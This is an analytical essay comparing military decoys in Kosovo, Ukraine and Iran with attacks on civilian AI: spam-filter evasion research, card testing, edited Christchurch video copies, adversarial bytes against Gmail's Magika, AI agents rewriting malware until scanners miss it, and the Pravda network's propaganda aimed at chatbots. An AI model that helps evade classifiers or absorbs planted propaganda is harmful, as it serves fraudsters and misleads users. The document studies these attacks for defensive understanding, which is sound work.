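The figures differ partly because each source counted different things. NATO's review counted vehicles that a weapon had probably hit, even if the Serbs could repair them. The Serb general Nebojsa Pavkovic counted vehicles his forces had lost, and Newsweek counted wrecks that investigators found on the ground. A tank that lost a track and went back to Serbia for repair could therefore appear in NATO's figure but not in the two lower ones. Newsweek's count of 14 tanks also left out 12 self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air and which NATO included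 in its tank category. Adding them brings the count to 26.

The people counting also had a stake in the results. Pavkovic also claimed that his side had shot down 47 NATO planes, whereas Lambeth puts the number at two. On the American side, the Air & Space Forces Association's *True Blue* (2000) explains why the tank count mattered so much within the armed forces. A low count would help those who argue that only ground troops can defeat an army, and a high one would help the air force. Its author, Rebecca Grant, had advised the US Air Force on its analysis of the campaign, and she defends the high count. Nardulli, Perry and colleagues doubt it in *Disjointed War* (2002), a study the US Army paid for. Lambeth's study is more persuasive on this point because its conclusion went against its sponsor's interest. The Air Force paid for it, but Lambeth calls the effort against Serb ground units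 "essentially a failure".

#### NATO's two-source rule

NATO's reviewers began with 1,955 mission reports from aircrews, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000). They validated a strike only if at least one source besides the crew's report supported it. Fifteen kinds of source qualified, including cockpit video, satellite pictures, statements from airborne controllers and evidence found on the ground. The reviewers validated 1,102 strikes, 45 percent of them with two or more supporting sources and the rest with one.

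The two-source rule is weaker than it sounds, because one source was always the claim that the reviewers were testing. Castle (1999) objected in *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* that such findings "leave a lot on trust". Decoys make the problem worse. Lambeth cites an account of cockpit videos in which apparent tanks collapsed the instant a bomb struck them. With a sturdier dummy, the crew's report and the video from the same aircraft could agree and both be wrong.

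Critics also asked where the wrecks were. NATO answered that the Serbs had removed damaged vehicles, as armies normally do, and Castle reports that NATO's evidence included marks left by tanks being dragged away. But Nardulli and colleagues write that the team sent to study weapons effects on the ground found no drag marks. They add that Yugoslav forces had few heavy transporters and would have risked air attack by using them. Grant puts the number of transporters at about a hundred, but she is describing the withdrawal, when the bombing had stopped.

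Arms-control records do not settle the matter. Under a 1996 agreement, Yugoslavia declared 1,025 tanks at the start of 1999 and 1,016 a year later. Nardulli and colleagues warn that these figures depend on Yugoslavia's honesty and that inventories change for other reasons. The declared fall of nine is also smaller than the 14 tank wrecks that investigators found. Either the declaration was incomplete, replacements arrived, or some wrecks were old hulks that the army no longer counted. The number of tanks that left Kosovo is also in dispute. *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato* (Fisk, 1999) reports that NATO officers logged 250 undamaged tanks in the first stage of the retreat alone. Lambeth cites a count of 220 for the whole withdrawal, but Nardulli and colleagues write that nobody made a count.

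#### How many of the strikes hit decoys?

The review identified 25 decoys among the 1,102 validated strikes, or about 2 percent. That figure leaves out the 853 mission reports that the reviewers could not validate. If every one of those strikes had hit a decoy, the share would have been

(25 + 853) ÷ 1,955 ≈ 45 percent.

The true figure is very unlikely to be as high as 45 percent, because an unvalidated strike may have missed, hit bare ground, or destroyed a real vehicle that no camera recorded. At NATO's press conference in September 1999, for example, a pilot said that bombing near Mount Pastrik had destroyed "quite a few vehicles". Nardulli and colleagues mention no decoys there, and report that searchers found no destroyed equipment, not even fragments. But 45 percent is a ceiling only if the reviewers recognised every decoy among the strikes they validated.

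Castle breaks down 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Investigators confirmed 26 on site and validated 67 from other evidence. Another 19 were duplicate reports, 9 had hit decoys, and 60 remained unconfirmed. Decoys therefore make up 5 percent of the reports if none of the unconfirmed strikes hit one, and 38 percent if all of them did. The Air & Space Forces Association describes the same 60 strikes as probable hits on real tanks.

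An earlier correction suggests that decoys had more success. According to Lambeth, NATO first claimed to have disabled 150 tanks, but its supreme commander, General Wesley Clark, cut the number to 110 after learning that many had been decoys. If decoys explained the whole cut, they would make up 40 of the 150, or 27 percent, but Lambeth does not say that they did, and the later review found only nine decoys.

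The evidence is consistent with decoys having been almost anything from a small nuisance to a major drain on the bombing. The Serb army also had other protection, so the evidence doesn't support the popular story that dummies saved it. Nardulli and colleagues count only 21 days of good weather out of 78. NATO's rules required pilots to positively identify targets, and Serb units could leave their tanks under cover because no ground invasion threatened them.

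#### Pilots who bombed decoys on purpose

A strike on a decoy does not prove that the pilot mistook it for a real target. Drawing on his 28 combat missions over Kosovo in an A-10 attack aircraft, Haun (2019) explains in *Attacking Fielded Forces* that pilots at medium altitude could hardly tell decoys from vehicles, so they often attacked whatever they found. If the target vanished when the bomb struck, it had probably been a decoy. General John Jumper, who commanded US air forces in Europe, said they had "plenty of bombs for decoys". He thought it better to strike at once than to have crews circle within range of enemy fire while they decided whether a target was real.

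This policy can be sensible even if most targets are fake. Suppose that *p* is the chance that a target is real, *V* the value of destroying a real one, and *c* the value of the weapon. Attacking pays on average when

*p* × *V* > *c*.

Even if only one apparent tank in ten is real, attacking them all makes sense as long as a tank is worth more than ten bombs. It makes less sense when bombs are scarce, because each one then has a better use elsewhere. Haun makes the same point about later wars, in which air forces have relied on smaller stocks of expensive guided weapons.

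Haun went back to Kosovo in 2010 and visited six of the places he had attacked. Where he had seen the target himself, witnesses confirmed his reports. The exception was a barn that he had bombed because of nearby earthworks and muddy tank tracks. The Serbs had moved their tanks out the day before, and the farmer had put his tractor, car and 60 sheep inside. The attack was wasted even though nobody had built a decoy there. Haun could not check most decoy sites, because the Serbs had placed many of them away from main roads in areas that still held unexploded bombs.

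### Wooden rocket launchers in Ukraine

In the summer of 2022, Ukraine received HIMARS, truck-mounted American rocket launchers, and used them to hit Russian supply lines. Russia's defence minister ordered his generals to make long-range artillery a priority target. Ukraine then set out wooden decoys. Russian drones spotted the decoys and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired Kalibr cruise missiles at them. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles*, which summarises a Washington Post article, reports that the decoys drew at least 10 Kalibrs within a few weeks.

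That number comes from one senior Ukrainian official who spoke anonymously. Ukrainska Pravda repeats it but says "the first week", and since it also relies on the Washington Post, it is not a second source. The official had an obvious reason to advertise the decoys. Russia's statements offer some indirect support, because a US diplomat said Russia had claimed to have destroyed more HIMARS than the United States had sent. The Pentagon insisted that every launcher was accounted for. The military researcher George Barros suggested that some of the false Russian claims may have been honest mistakes about decoys, but Russia could also have invented them.

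Ukrainska Pravda gives two published estimates for the price of a Kalibr, $1 million and $6.5 million. Ten missiles would therefore have cost Russia

10 × $1 million = $10 million, or 10 × $6.5 million = $65 million.

Ukraine's spending is less clear because neither account gives the price of a wooden HIMARS. Taking the lower missile price, Ukraine came out ahead if every decoy drew a missile and each decoy cost less than $1 million. If only one decoy in ten drew a missile, each had to cost less than $100,000. A wooden launcher on a truck probably costs less than that, so the exchange very likely favoured Ukraine, provided that the official's number is roughly right.

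Smaller decoys can produce more extreme ratios. Volunteers in western Ukraine built copies of the Stugna, an anti-tank missile launcher, from metal, wood and drainpipes. The first ones cost $78 to $104 each and later ones about $26. In a video they received from the front, a soldier estimates that the Russians spent $20,000 worth of shells on each copy, which is nearly 200 times the price of the most expensive copies and nearly 800 times that of the cheapest. But the volunteers had supplied up to 200 copies, and soldiers send videos only of those the enemy attacked, so these ratios leave out any copies that drew no fire.

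A cost ratio also leaves out what the missile would otherwise have hit. A wooden launcher that draws a Kalibr away from a power station has saved the power station, whatever the missile cost, but if the missile would otherwise have landed in an empty field, the decoy has only used up a missile. A decoy producer quoted by Ukrainska Pravda says military experts believe proper use of decoys can cut equipment losses by 30 to 50 percent, but the article gives no data for this. The producer also warns that careless use can do harm by teaching the enemy to scout thoroughly before firing.

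Some decoys were used to look for informers as well as to draw missiles. Before the real launchers arrived, a large Ukrainian company built a moving replica on a truck, with a crew. Specialists followed in a second vehicle and looked for people reporting the replica's movements to Russia. This could have succeeded without the replica drawing any fire, so missile counts don't fully measure how well such decoys worked.

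### Russia's unarmed drones

Since 2024 Russia has sent unarmed drones along with its armed Shahed attack drones. Ukraine's defenders must quickly decide which to shoot at, and the numbers are far larger than in Kosovo. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) uses official Ukrainian figures, which began to separate strike drones from the total in September 2025. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVI* (Welsch, 2026) gives a total and a percentage for April 2026.

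| Month | Drones launched | Strike drones | Decoys | Decoy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 3,063 | 2,235 | 42% |
| November 2025 | 5,447 | 3,355 | 2,092 | 38% |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 3,065 | 2,066 | 40% |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | about 4,280 | about 2,300 | 35% |

The share of decoys varies from night to night. Anokhin finds that they usually make up a larger share of mass attacks and as little as 20 percent of small ones. By late 2026, jet-powered Shaheds left less room for decoys. h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026) reports more than 1,900 drones in the last full week of November, of which 1,126 were jet-powered Shaheds. Decoys could have made up at most a little over 40 percent of the total, and the actual share was lower because Russia also sent some ordinary Shaheds.

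#### What it costs to shoot one down

Maurin puts the price of a Russian decoy drone below $10,000, so the decoys of April 2026 cost Russia at most $23 million. A Western surface-to-air missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. Firing one $500,000 missile at each decoy would have cost Ukraine about $1.15 billion, or 50 times as much as Russia spent. But Ukraine has also developed cheap interceptor drones, including the $2,500 Sting. One Sting for each decoy would have cost less than $6 million. Ukraine can use up to four Stings on a $10,000 decoy without spending more than Russia did.

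The exchange therefore depends almost entirely on what the defender fires, and there appears to be no public count of the missiles, interceptor drones or shells Ukraine has used on decoys. Ukraine's totals also combine drones it shot down with drones it stopped by jamming, which uses no interceptors. Financial cost is only part of the burden. Welsch explains that crews have to calculate a Shahed's path in advance because an interceptor drone is not much faster than its target. A decoy that resembles a Shahed on radar can take up that effort too, even when a cheap weapon brings it down.

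Ukraine did run short of one expensive interceptor in 2026, the PAC-3 missile for the Patriot system. Ukraine intercepted 17 percent of ballistic missiles in April, down from an average of 37 percent in the first quarter. But Welsch attributes the shortage to heavy American use of the PAC-3 during the war with Iran and does not blame Russian decoys.

#### A large share is not proof of success

A high interception rate is ambiguous when many of the targets are decoys. Ukraine counts a downed decoy as an interception, even though Russia built the decoy to draw fire. Hits by armed drones are a better measure. If decoys protect armed drones, each armed drone should be more likely to get through when many decoys fly with it.

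Anokhin's figures for December 2025 don't show this. Over the whole month, Russia scored 29 hits per 100 strike drones launched. On the night of 5–6 December, it launched 653 drones, more than half of them decoys, and scored 20 hits per 100 strike drones. On 26–27 December, it launched 519 drones, 42 percent of them decoys, and scored about 8. Small attacks often did much better. This comparison doesn't prove that decoys are useless, because the small attacks tended to strike near the front or the border, where the flight is short, while mass attacks went deeper into Ukraine. The mass attacks might have done even worse without decoys.

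Decoys may help Russia's missiles more than its armed drones. Anokhin argues that the big waves mostly serve to exhaust the defences so that more of Russia's costly missiles get through. Welsch's figures for one night, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*, count against this. In the large attack of 2 June 2026, Ukraine stopped 96 percent of the most common type of cruise missile and 33 percent of the Iskander-M ballistic missiles, compared with May averages of 78 percent for all cruise missiles and 26 percent for all ballistic missiles. Russia launched a record 7,503 drones in May, but Ukraine intercepted 91.5 percent of them, and the number of places hit fell from 595 in April to 458. Welsch concludes that saturation had brought Russia no greater success so far.

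The interception rate had fallen again by the autumn, to about 82 percent in November according to Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*. Faster armed drones are a more likely reason than decoys. In the last full week of November, Ukraine shot down 77 percent of the jet-powered Shaheds and stopped 91 percent of all the others, decoys included. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, reports that 255 jets escaped being shot down, compared with roughly 70 of the rest. The decoys may have distracted crews who would otherwise have caught more jets, but we can't tell from these totals.

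Russia has made it risky for defenders to ignore decoys. Some of its decoys have long carried cameras or small charges. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) reports on a new version of the foam Gerbera decoy which, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, carries a 25-kilogram warhead and can fly 1,200 kilometres. Defenders who have learned to ignore Gerberas may now let an armed one through.

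The rule that justified bombing dummies in Kosovo also applies here. If 60 percent of incoming drones carry warheads and an interceptor costs $2,500, shooting at an unidentified drone is worth the cost whenever an armed one would do more than about $4,200 of damage. A drone that hits a block of flats would do far more than that. Decoys barely affect the decision to shoot while cheap interceptors last, but they become dangerous when the defenders run out of interceptors or crews to launch them.

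### Iran, and the search for a case involving AI

The 2026 war with Iran has produced claims about decoys on both sides but little measurable evidence. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes wreckage that is the clearest evidence so far that American forces used ADM-160s over Iran. These are small flying decoys that imitate aircraft on radar. The wreckage does not show whether Iran's defenders mistook them for real aircraft.

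*Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, makes the opposite claim, that American strikes hit empty crates, abandoned boats and decoys. It offers footage of the strikes as proof that the Americans had run out of worthwhile targets, but video of a bomb hitting a crate cannot show what the attackers believed was inside. No independent count of the decoys either side hit appears to be public.

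There is no publicly known case in which anyone measured an AI, rather than a person, choosing a decoy in combat. Pilots chose the targets in Kosovo. The accounts of the wooden HIMARS mention drones and missile ships but no software that recognised launchers. The dummy guns at Zhurihe reportedly fooled AI-assisted targeting, but only in a drill. Maurin hypothesises that decoys work against automated classifiers mainly when the software first encounters them.

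To measure such a case, an investigator would need the model's record of what it detected and how confident it was, and would also need to know whether a person approved the strike and what was actually at the target. Detections and confidence levels might be easier to get from software than from people, since a program can log every detection while a pilot has to remember. But armies have good reason to keep those logs secret, because an enemy could learn from them which decoys work.

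## Who attacks civilian AI, and how?

Civilian operators have less reason than armies to hide how often attackers try to deceive their software, so more figures are public. Most of these attackers are criminals, though some work for governments and others only want attention.

### Spam and the start of adversarial learning

Spammers send bulk messages to sell products or steal passwords, and they earn nothing from messages that land in the junk folder. Filters that learned from examples of spam worked well at first. Spammers then broke up suspicious words with stray punctuation and added words that rarely appear in spam. When engineers taught the filters to catch these tricks, spammers found others.

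Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled this contest as a mathematical game in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). They pointed out that nearly all machine learning methods assumed the software's behaviour did not affect the data. Some methods could adapt to gradual change, such as new topics in people's email, but not to change caused by the filter itself.

The filter in their game was of a type called naive Bayes, then the standard choice for spam. It gives each word a weight,

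weight = log [P(word | spam) ÷ P(word | legitimate email)],

which is positive for words that are more common in spam and negative for words that are more common in legitimate email. The filter adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold.

A spammer who knows the weights can work out the cheapest set of changes that would get a message through. Making them pays only if

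cost of the changes < gain from delivering the message.

If a message scores 6 points too many to pass the filter, and each innocent word such as "syntax" takes off 2, adding three such words will get it through. In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 units for a delivered message and lost 1 for each added word, so the spammer could add up to 20 words. In response, the filter works out which spam messages the spammer could have turned into the one it received, and treats the likelihood of those originals as evidence of spam.

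Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages when they were undisguised and all 481 after the simulated spammer added words. The filter that anticipated the spammer missed 93 and blocked no legitimate email. It did worse when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 messages, but the ordinary filter missed 408.

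These results depend on generous assumptions. Each side knew the other's costs, and the spammer knew the filter's weights but did not know that the filter would adapt. When the researchers let the two sides keep playing, they never reached a stable outcome. Words the spammer overused became suspicious, so the spammer dropped them. The next filter then stopped treating those words as suspicious, and the spammer went back to them.

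In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek called these assumptions unrealistic and asked what a spammer could do with less knowledge. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages labelled as spam or legitimate by Hotmail users. The maximum entropy filter also adds up weights, but it chooses them specifically to separate the two kinds of email. It missed 31 percent less spam than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek then estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

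A spammer with no feedback from the filter has to guess which words to add to a message. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers were already padding their messages with them. Common English words helped, but it usually took a thousand or more. The words that worked best were common in ordinary writing and rare in public collections of spam. A spammer with an account behind the filter can do better by sending test messages and seeing which ones arrive.

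| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guesses, no test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
| Quick search with test messages | 59 words, 3,083 tests | 20 words, 4,262 tests |
| Thorough search with test messages | 29 words, 61,982 tests | 9 words, 68,987 tests |

The more accurate filter was easier to beat once the spammer could test it, because it relied heavily on a few words. Whether the tests are worth sending depends on how many people use the filter. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million messages past a filter, but considered that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

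The only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filters often. Before retraining, the attacks reduced the amount of spam the filters blocked by 63 to nearly 100 percent. After the researchers added 5,000 recent messages, including disguised spam, to the training data and gave them extra weight, both filters did about as well as before the attack. But the researchers did not let the simulated spammer search for new words to get past the retrained filters. They assume "(and hope!)" that filters can be retrained faster than spammers can find new lists of words.

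Research on adversarial learning as a general problem largely began with this work. Dalvi and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic method, although researchers on fraud and counter-terrorism had already noticed that their opponents adapted. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with almost the same title, calls their approach pioneering. Lowd and Meek also wrote a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, about how an attacker can learn enough about a filter to defeat it. This history counts against Tangredi's view that industry designed commercial AI without deception in mind.

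It does not prove that spam filters faced the strongest opponents. Dalvi and colleagues chose spam partly because data was easier to obtain than in many other fields with adversaries. They listed aerial surveillance as a similar arms race, in which camouflage grows increasingly sophisticated, and they used the term "minimum cost camouflage" for the successful disguise that takes a spammer the least effort.

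People still use spam to commit crimes. The FBI received 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing (here, posing as a trusted sender) in 2025, more than in any other category, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Complaints are a poor measure of volume, because people seldom report a message they recognised as fraudulent and deleted.

### Stolen cards and small payments

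In payment fraud, one criminal steals card details and another buys them in bulk, without knowing which cards still work. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, describes how "card testers" find out by running programs that attempt a tiny payment with each card. *‘The perfect storm’* (Taylor, 2025), an article for Mastercard, gives the example of an 88-cent charge, which many cardholders would not notice. The tester learns from the response which cards are active and can sell them to someone who will make larger purchases. In another version, which American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam* calls an enumeration attack, criminals use software to guess card numbers in rapid succession.

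At the peak of one wave in 2022, Stripe blocked more than 20 million card tests a day. One program can make many attempts, so this count is a poor measure of how many people were involved. Stripe responded by limiting how many requests its system would process in a short time, updating its models faster and building a new model for card testing. It had trouble training the new model because card networks do not report which payments were tests. A tester may therefore get clearer feedback than the engineers trying to stop the tests. Stripe reports that it halved the number of attacks that got through and did not block more legitimate payments, but it sells the software it is describing.

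Card testers can hide a few thousand transactions among the payments of a large business. A newer Stripe model improved detection of such attacks on large businesses by 64 percent, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

National figures give a better idea of how much defenders stop. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, puts losses from payments that customers had not authorised at £703 million in 2025. Banks stopped another £1.68 billion, so their success rate was

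1.68 ÷ (1.68 + 0.70) ≈ 70 percent.

That is a percentage of the money, not the attempts. Thieves seem to be making more and smaller attempts. The average loss in a card fraud case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, while the number of cases reached a record 3.8 million. The consumer group Which? suggests that thieves may be choosing smaller sums to avoid the banks' fraud detectors. *Adversarial classification* described the same tactic in 2018 as an example of how fraudsters learn. But UK Finance credits security checks such as one-time passcodes with reducing the average loss, so smaller sums may also mean the defences are working.

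Thieves have responded to passcodes by persuading customers to reveal them. They also trick customers into sending the money themselves, which cost British victims £576 million in 2025, 19 percent more than the year before. Investment scams often begin with small payments that look normal, which makes it harder for a bank to recognise the larger ones that follow. The fraud detector then has to detect fraud in a payment that the real customer made from their usual account.

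European figures are similar in this respect. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) puts fraud at €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion. That was only about 0.002 percent of the value of all transactions. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require strong authentication. The difference suggests that thieves look for weak defences, although foreign payments may be riskier for other reasons too. The two authorities also report more cases of criminals manipulating customers into approving payments.

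Most of the money lost to online crime is a poor measure of pressure on AI. Americans reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI in 2025. Card and cheque fraud accounted for only $282 million, little more than 1 percent of the total, though the true share of card fraud is probably higher because people whose bank refunds them have less reason to complain to the FBI. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion, and it works mainly by deceiving a person. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about war, where an enemy often has cheaper methods than attacking the model.

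Criminals also use AI. In its first count of such cases, the FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of more than $893 million, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Victims often can't tell whether a message or voice was made with AI, so this count could be much too high or too low.

### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast, and nobody reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the original after police contacted the company, but by then at least one viewer had saved a copy and posted a link to it on 8chan, an online message board.

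Facebook already had two automatic defences against such material, and they failed for different reasons. One was a set of models trained to recognise violence, and the other was a system that compared uploads with videos the company had already banned.

The models did not flag the live broadcast. Rosen (2019), then a Facebook vice-president, explains in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that the company had too few examples of such footage to train them on. More sensitive models could also have flagged thousands of harmless live video game streams, which look similar, and reviewers might have missed a real attack among them. Nobody had altered the broadcast to deceive the models, so this was an ordinary failure on unfamiliar inputs, which ARI distinguishes from failure under attack.

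Deliberate evasion came afterwards. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) describes how Facebook computed a digital fingerprint of the original video so that its system could find and remove visually similar copies. In the first 24 hours, the company removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked more than 1.2 million of them during upload and removed the other roughly 300,000 after they had appeared. About a fifth of the copies Facebook found had therefore got past the first check, and the real proportion must have been higher if any copies went unnoticed.

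Rosen attributes many of the misses to a core group who worked together to keep uploading versions edited to defeat the matching system. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct variants. But many other people made detection harder without meaning to, for example by filming a television or recording their own screen. Some shared the video to condemn it. Only some of the 1.5 million copies the system had to handle therefore came from people trying to deceive it, and that share is unknown.

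Uploaders who wanted to deceive Facebook's detection system could test each version by posting it and seeing whether it stayed up. They gained attention and spread the killer's message, and a failed attempt took only a few minutes. Facebook responded by adding a system that matched the soundtrack, which often stayed intact when someone changed the picture. It also shared the variants with other companies through a joint database, so that an edit that worked on Facebook would not automatically work elsewhere.

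The company had about 15,000 people reviewing content at the time. They could correct the software's errors only after a copy had appeared, and anyone who had saved the copy before they removed it could still share it.

### Malware and the scanners that look for it

People who write malware, or harmful software, want to steal passwords, take over computers or lock files for ransom. Many rent or buy their tools. In 2025 the Justice Department seized internet domains used to run LummaC2, a password-stealing service whose customers had targeted millions of people. Other suppliers help customers evade antivirus software. "Crypting" services disguise a malicious program, and "counter-antivirus" services let customers check whether the disguise works.

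Criminals can use these services to test malware before deploying it. One of them, AVCheck, let customers scan a file with many antivirus programs without alerting the companies that made the programs, according to TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*. Private testing lets attackers fail without giving the defender an example to learn from. The Justice Department's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* describes the operation against four domains on 27 May 2025 and alleges that the services had links to known ransomware groups.

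A week earlier, police in several countries had acted against some of the most widely used malware. They obtained arrest warrants for 20 people, took down more than 300 servers and seized over €3 million in cryptocurrency, according to Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025). Defenders of civilian AI can thus disrupt attackers' businesses as well as improve their own software.

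In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested what a skilled attacker could do to Gmail. Scanning every attachment thoroughly would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail first uses a model called Magika to identify the file's type. It then sends the file to a suitable scanner, such as one for PDFs. If Magika gets the type wrong, a malicious file may go to a scanner that isn't designed to detect it.

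Google had published Magika, parameters included, and was using the same version in Gmail, so the researchers had white-box access to a model in real use. They made Magika mistake a file's type in 90 percent of cases by changing 13 bytes of the file, and with Google's permission they showed that such a file could pass through the whole system. They then developed a defence, which Google has since deployed. A well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded against the defended model 20 percent of the time.

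Magika still identified the types of ordinary files more accurately than the older rules and allowed Google to send 11 percent more files to its specialised scanners. It therefore helped Gmail against attackers who did not target the model, but it also created a new weakness that others could exploit. Nasr and colleagues want to make attacks on the model difficult enough that it is no longer the weakest part of the system, though they do not promise to remove such weaknesses completely.

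Criminals rarely seem to use mathematically computed attacks of this kind. Nasr and colleagues know of very few cases in which real attackers have used them to harm a working system, and suggest that there is usually an easier way. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), citing other work, says there is no concrete evidence that any real intruder has used this method against software that detects intruders on computer networks, partly because outsiders normally have neither the model's parameters nor a way to query it. Outsiders did have the parameters of Gmail's model, which had been published. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, since a successful evasion raises no alarm, but simple disguises have worked well enough that few criminals would need anything better.

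As with adversarial patches in war, research may therefore exaggerate how sophisticated the usual attacker is.

### What a spammer has that a soldier lacks

The 2005 spam experiment gives a rough idea of how much feedback helps an attacker. A spammer who could send test messages could use a disguise about 4 times smaller against one filter, and 16 times smaller against the other, than a spammer who couldn't. Russian soldiers who paint a truck are more like the spammer without test messages, because they can test the paint on their own drones but not on Ukraine's, unless they have captured one.

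Spammers and card thieves also lose much less than soldiers when an attempt fails. A rejected message costs almost nothing, and a thief learns from a rejected card which number to throw away, but an army can lose a truck and its crew when camouflage fails. Attempts that risk so little can also be far more numerous. Stripe blocked over 20 million card tests a day at the peak, whereas Russia launched only about 2,300 decoy drones in all of April 2026.

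Successful criminals can use their profits to fund more attacks, but an attack that costs more than it earns isn't worth repeating. Making attacks unprofitable would have done less to deter the people who edited the Christchurch video, because they weren't trying to make money. An army may likewise accept a loss on a single deception if it helps to win a battle.

Civilian attackers have much less control over the physical scene than armies do. A spammer writes every word of a message but cannot change the rest of the recipient's mail. A thief chooses the size and time of a payment but usually has to fit it into the cardholder's purchase history. An army can fill a valley with decoys and smoke while jamming the drones above it, so that several sensors fail together. It can also use force, such as a missile strike on a data centre, which is not an option for a card thief trying to get past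 a fraud detector.

Criminals also have less use for false positives than militaries do. A spammer usually gains nothing when a filter blocks legitimate email. Dalvi and colleagues built their game around false negatives and mentioned opponents who seek false positives only as a variation for later work. Their model is a fairly good fit for a military that camouflages its tanks, but not for one that sets out inflatable decoys to be mistaken for real tanks.

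## Do state-backed attackers erase the difference between civilian and military adversaries?

Governments attack civilian systems too, and they employ professional spies, which few spammers or card thieves do. ARI describes the military opponent as a peer intelligence service, but intelligence services also break into companies. If the same services attack banks, power grids, social platforms and AI companies, one could argue that civilian AI already faces opponents as capable as those military AI faces.

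People who make this argument often treat three kinds of state activity as one. A state may attack a civilian AI system, for example by planting false stories for chatbots to repeat. It may use AI to attack something else. Or it may attack a civilian network or receiver that contains no AI. Only attacks on civilian AI systems are directly relevant to the claim. The other two show that states are willing to attack civilians, but a break-in at a power company is weak evidence of how hard anyone is trying to fool a fraud detector.

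### Spies who use AI

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic, to automate much of its hacking. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) reports that the group's targets included banks, technology firms, chemical makers and government agencies, and that it breached a small number of them. The hackers used AI as a tool, so the case is not evidence that a state tried to deceive a bank's own models.

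A newer case is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI to send deceptive emails, sort stolen data and maintain their malware. When a security product detected one of their programs, AI agents rewrote the program until the product no longer detected it. Many security products use machine learning, so this was probably also an attack on civilian AI. AVCheck offered criminals similar private testing, but these hackers also automated the rewriting.

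The same hackers broke into at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests to servers the hackers controlled. In that part of the operation, the hackers attacked ordinary civilian networks, so counting it all as "a state attack involving AI" would exaggerate the pressure on AI systems.

Anthropic also argues that AI now lets lone hackers and criminals run campaigns that recently required many skilled people, and that investigators can no longer tell from an attack's sophistication whether a state was behind it. If that is right, civilian and military opponents are becoming more alike partly because criminals are gaining abilities that only states used to have. But Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and novel, so they are poor evidence about the typical criminal.

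### Propaganda written for chatbots

The Pravda network is a better example of an apparent attack on civilian AI. Its roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network's output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to target chatbots rather than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

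A chatbot can take in an article through its training data or through a web search it runs to answer a question. Developers can quickly block a known propaganda site from search results, but removing the site's influence from a trained model may require expensive retraining.

Measurements of how much the network affects chatbots' answers differ widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. A later study, run from Manchester and Bern, gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. Only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to the Australian university UTS (2025).

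Both results could be accurate. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had promoted, so its test was more likely to expose failures than a test on broader subjects. The chatbots may also have improved between the two tests. When the UTS article retried two of NewsGuard's prompts, ChatGPT and Copilot both called the claims false. However, the 5 percent figure comes from only 13 prompts, and one more that every chatbot got wrong would have more than doubled it.

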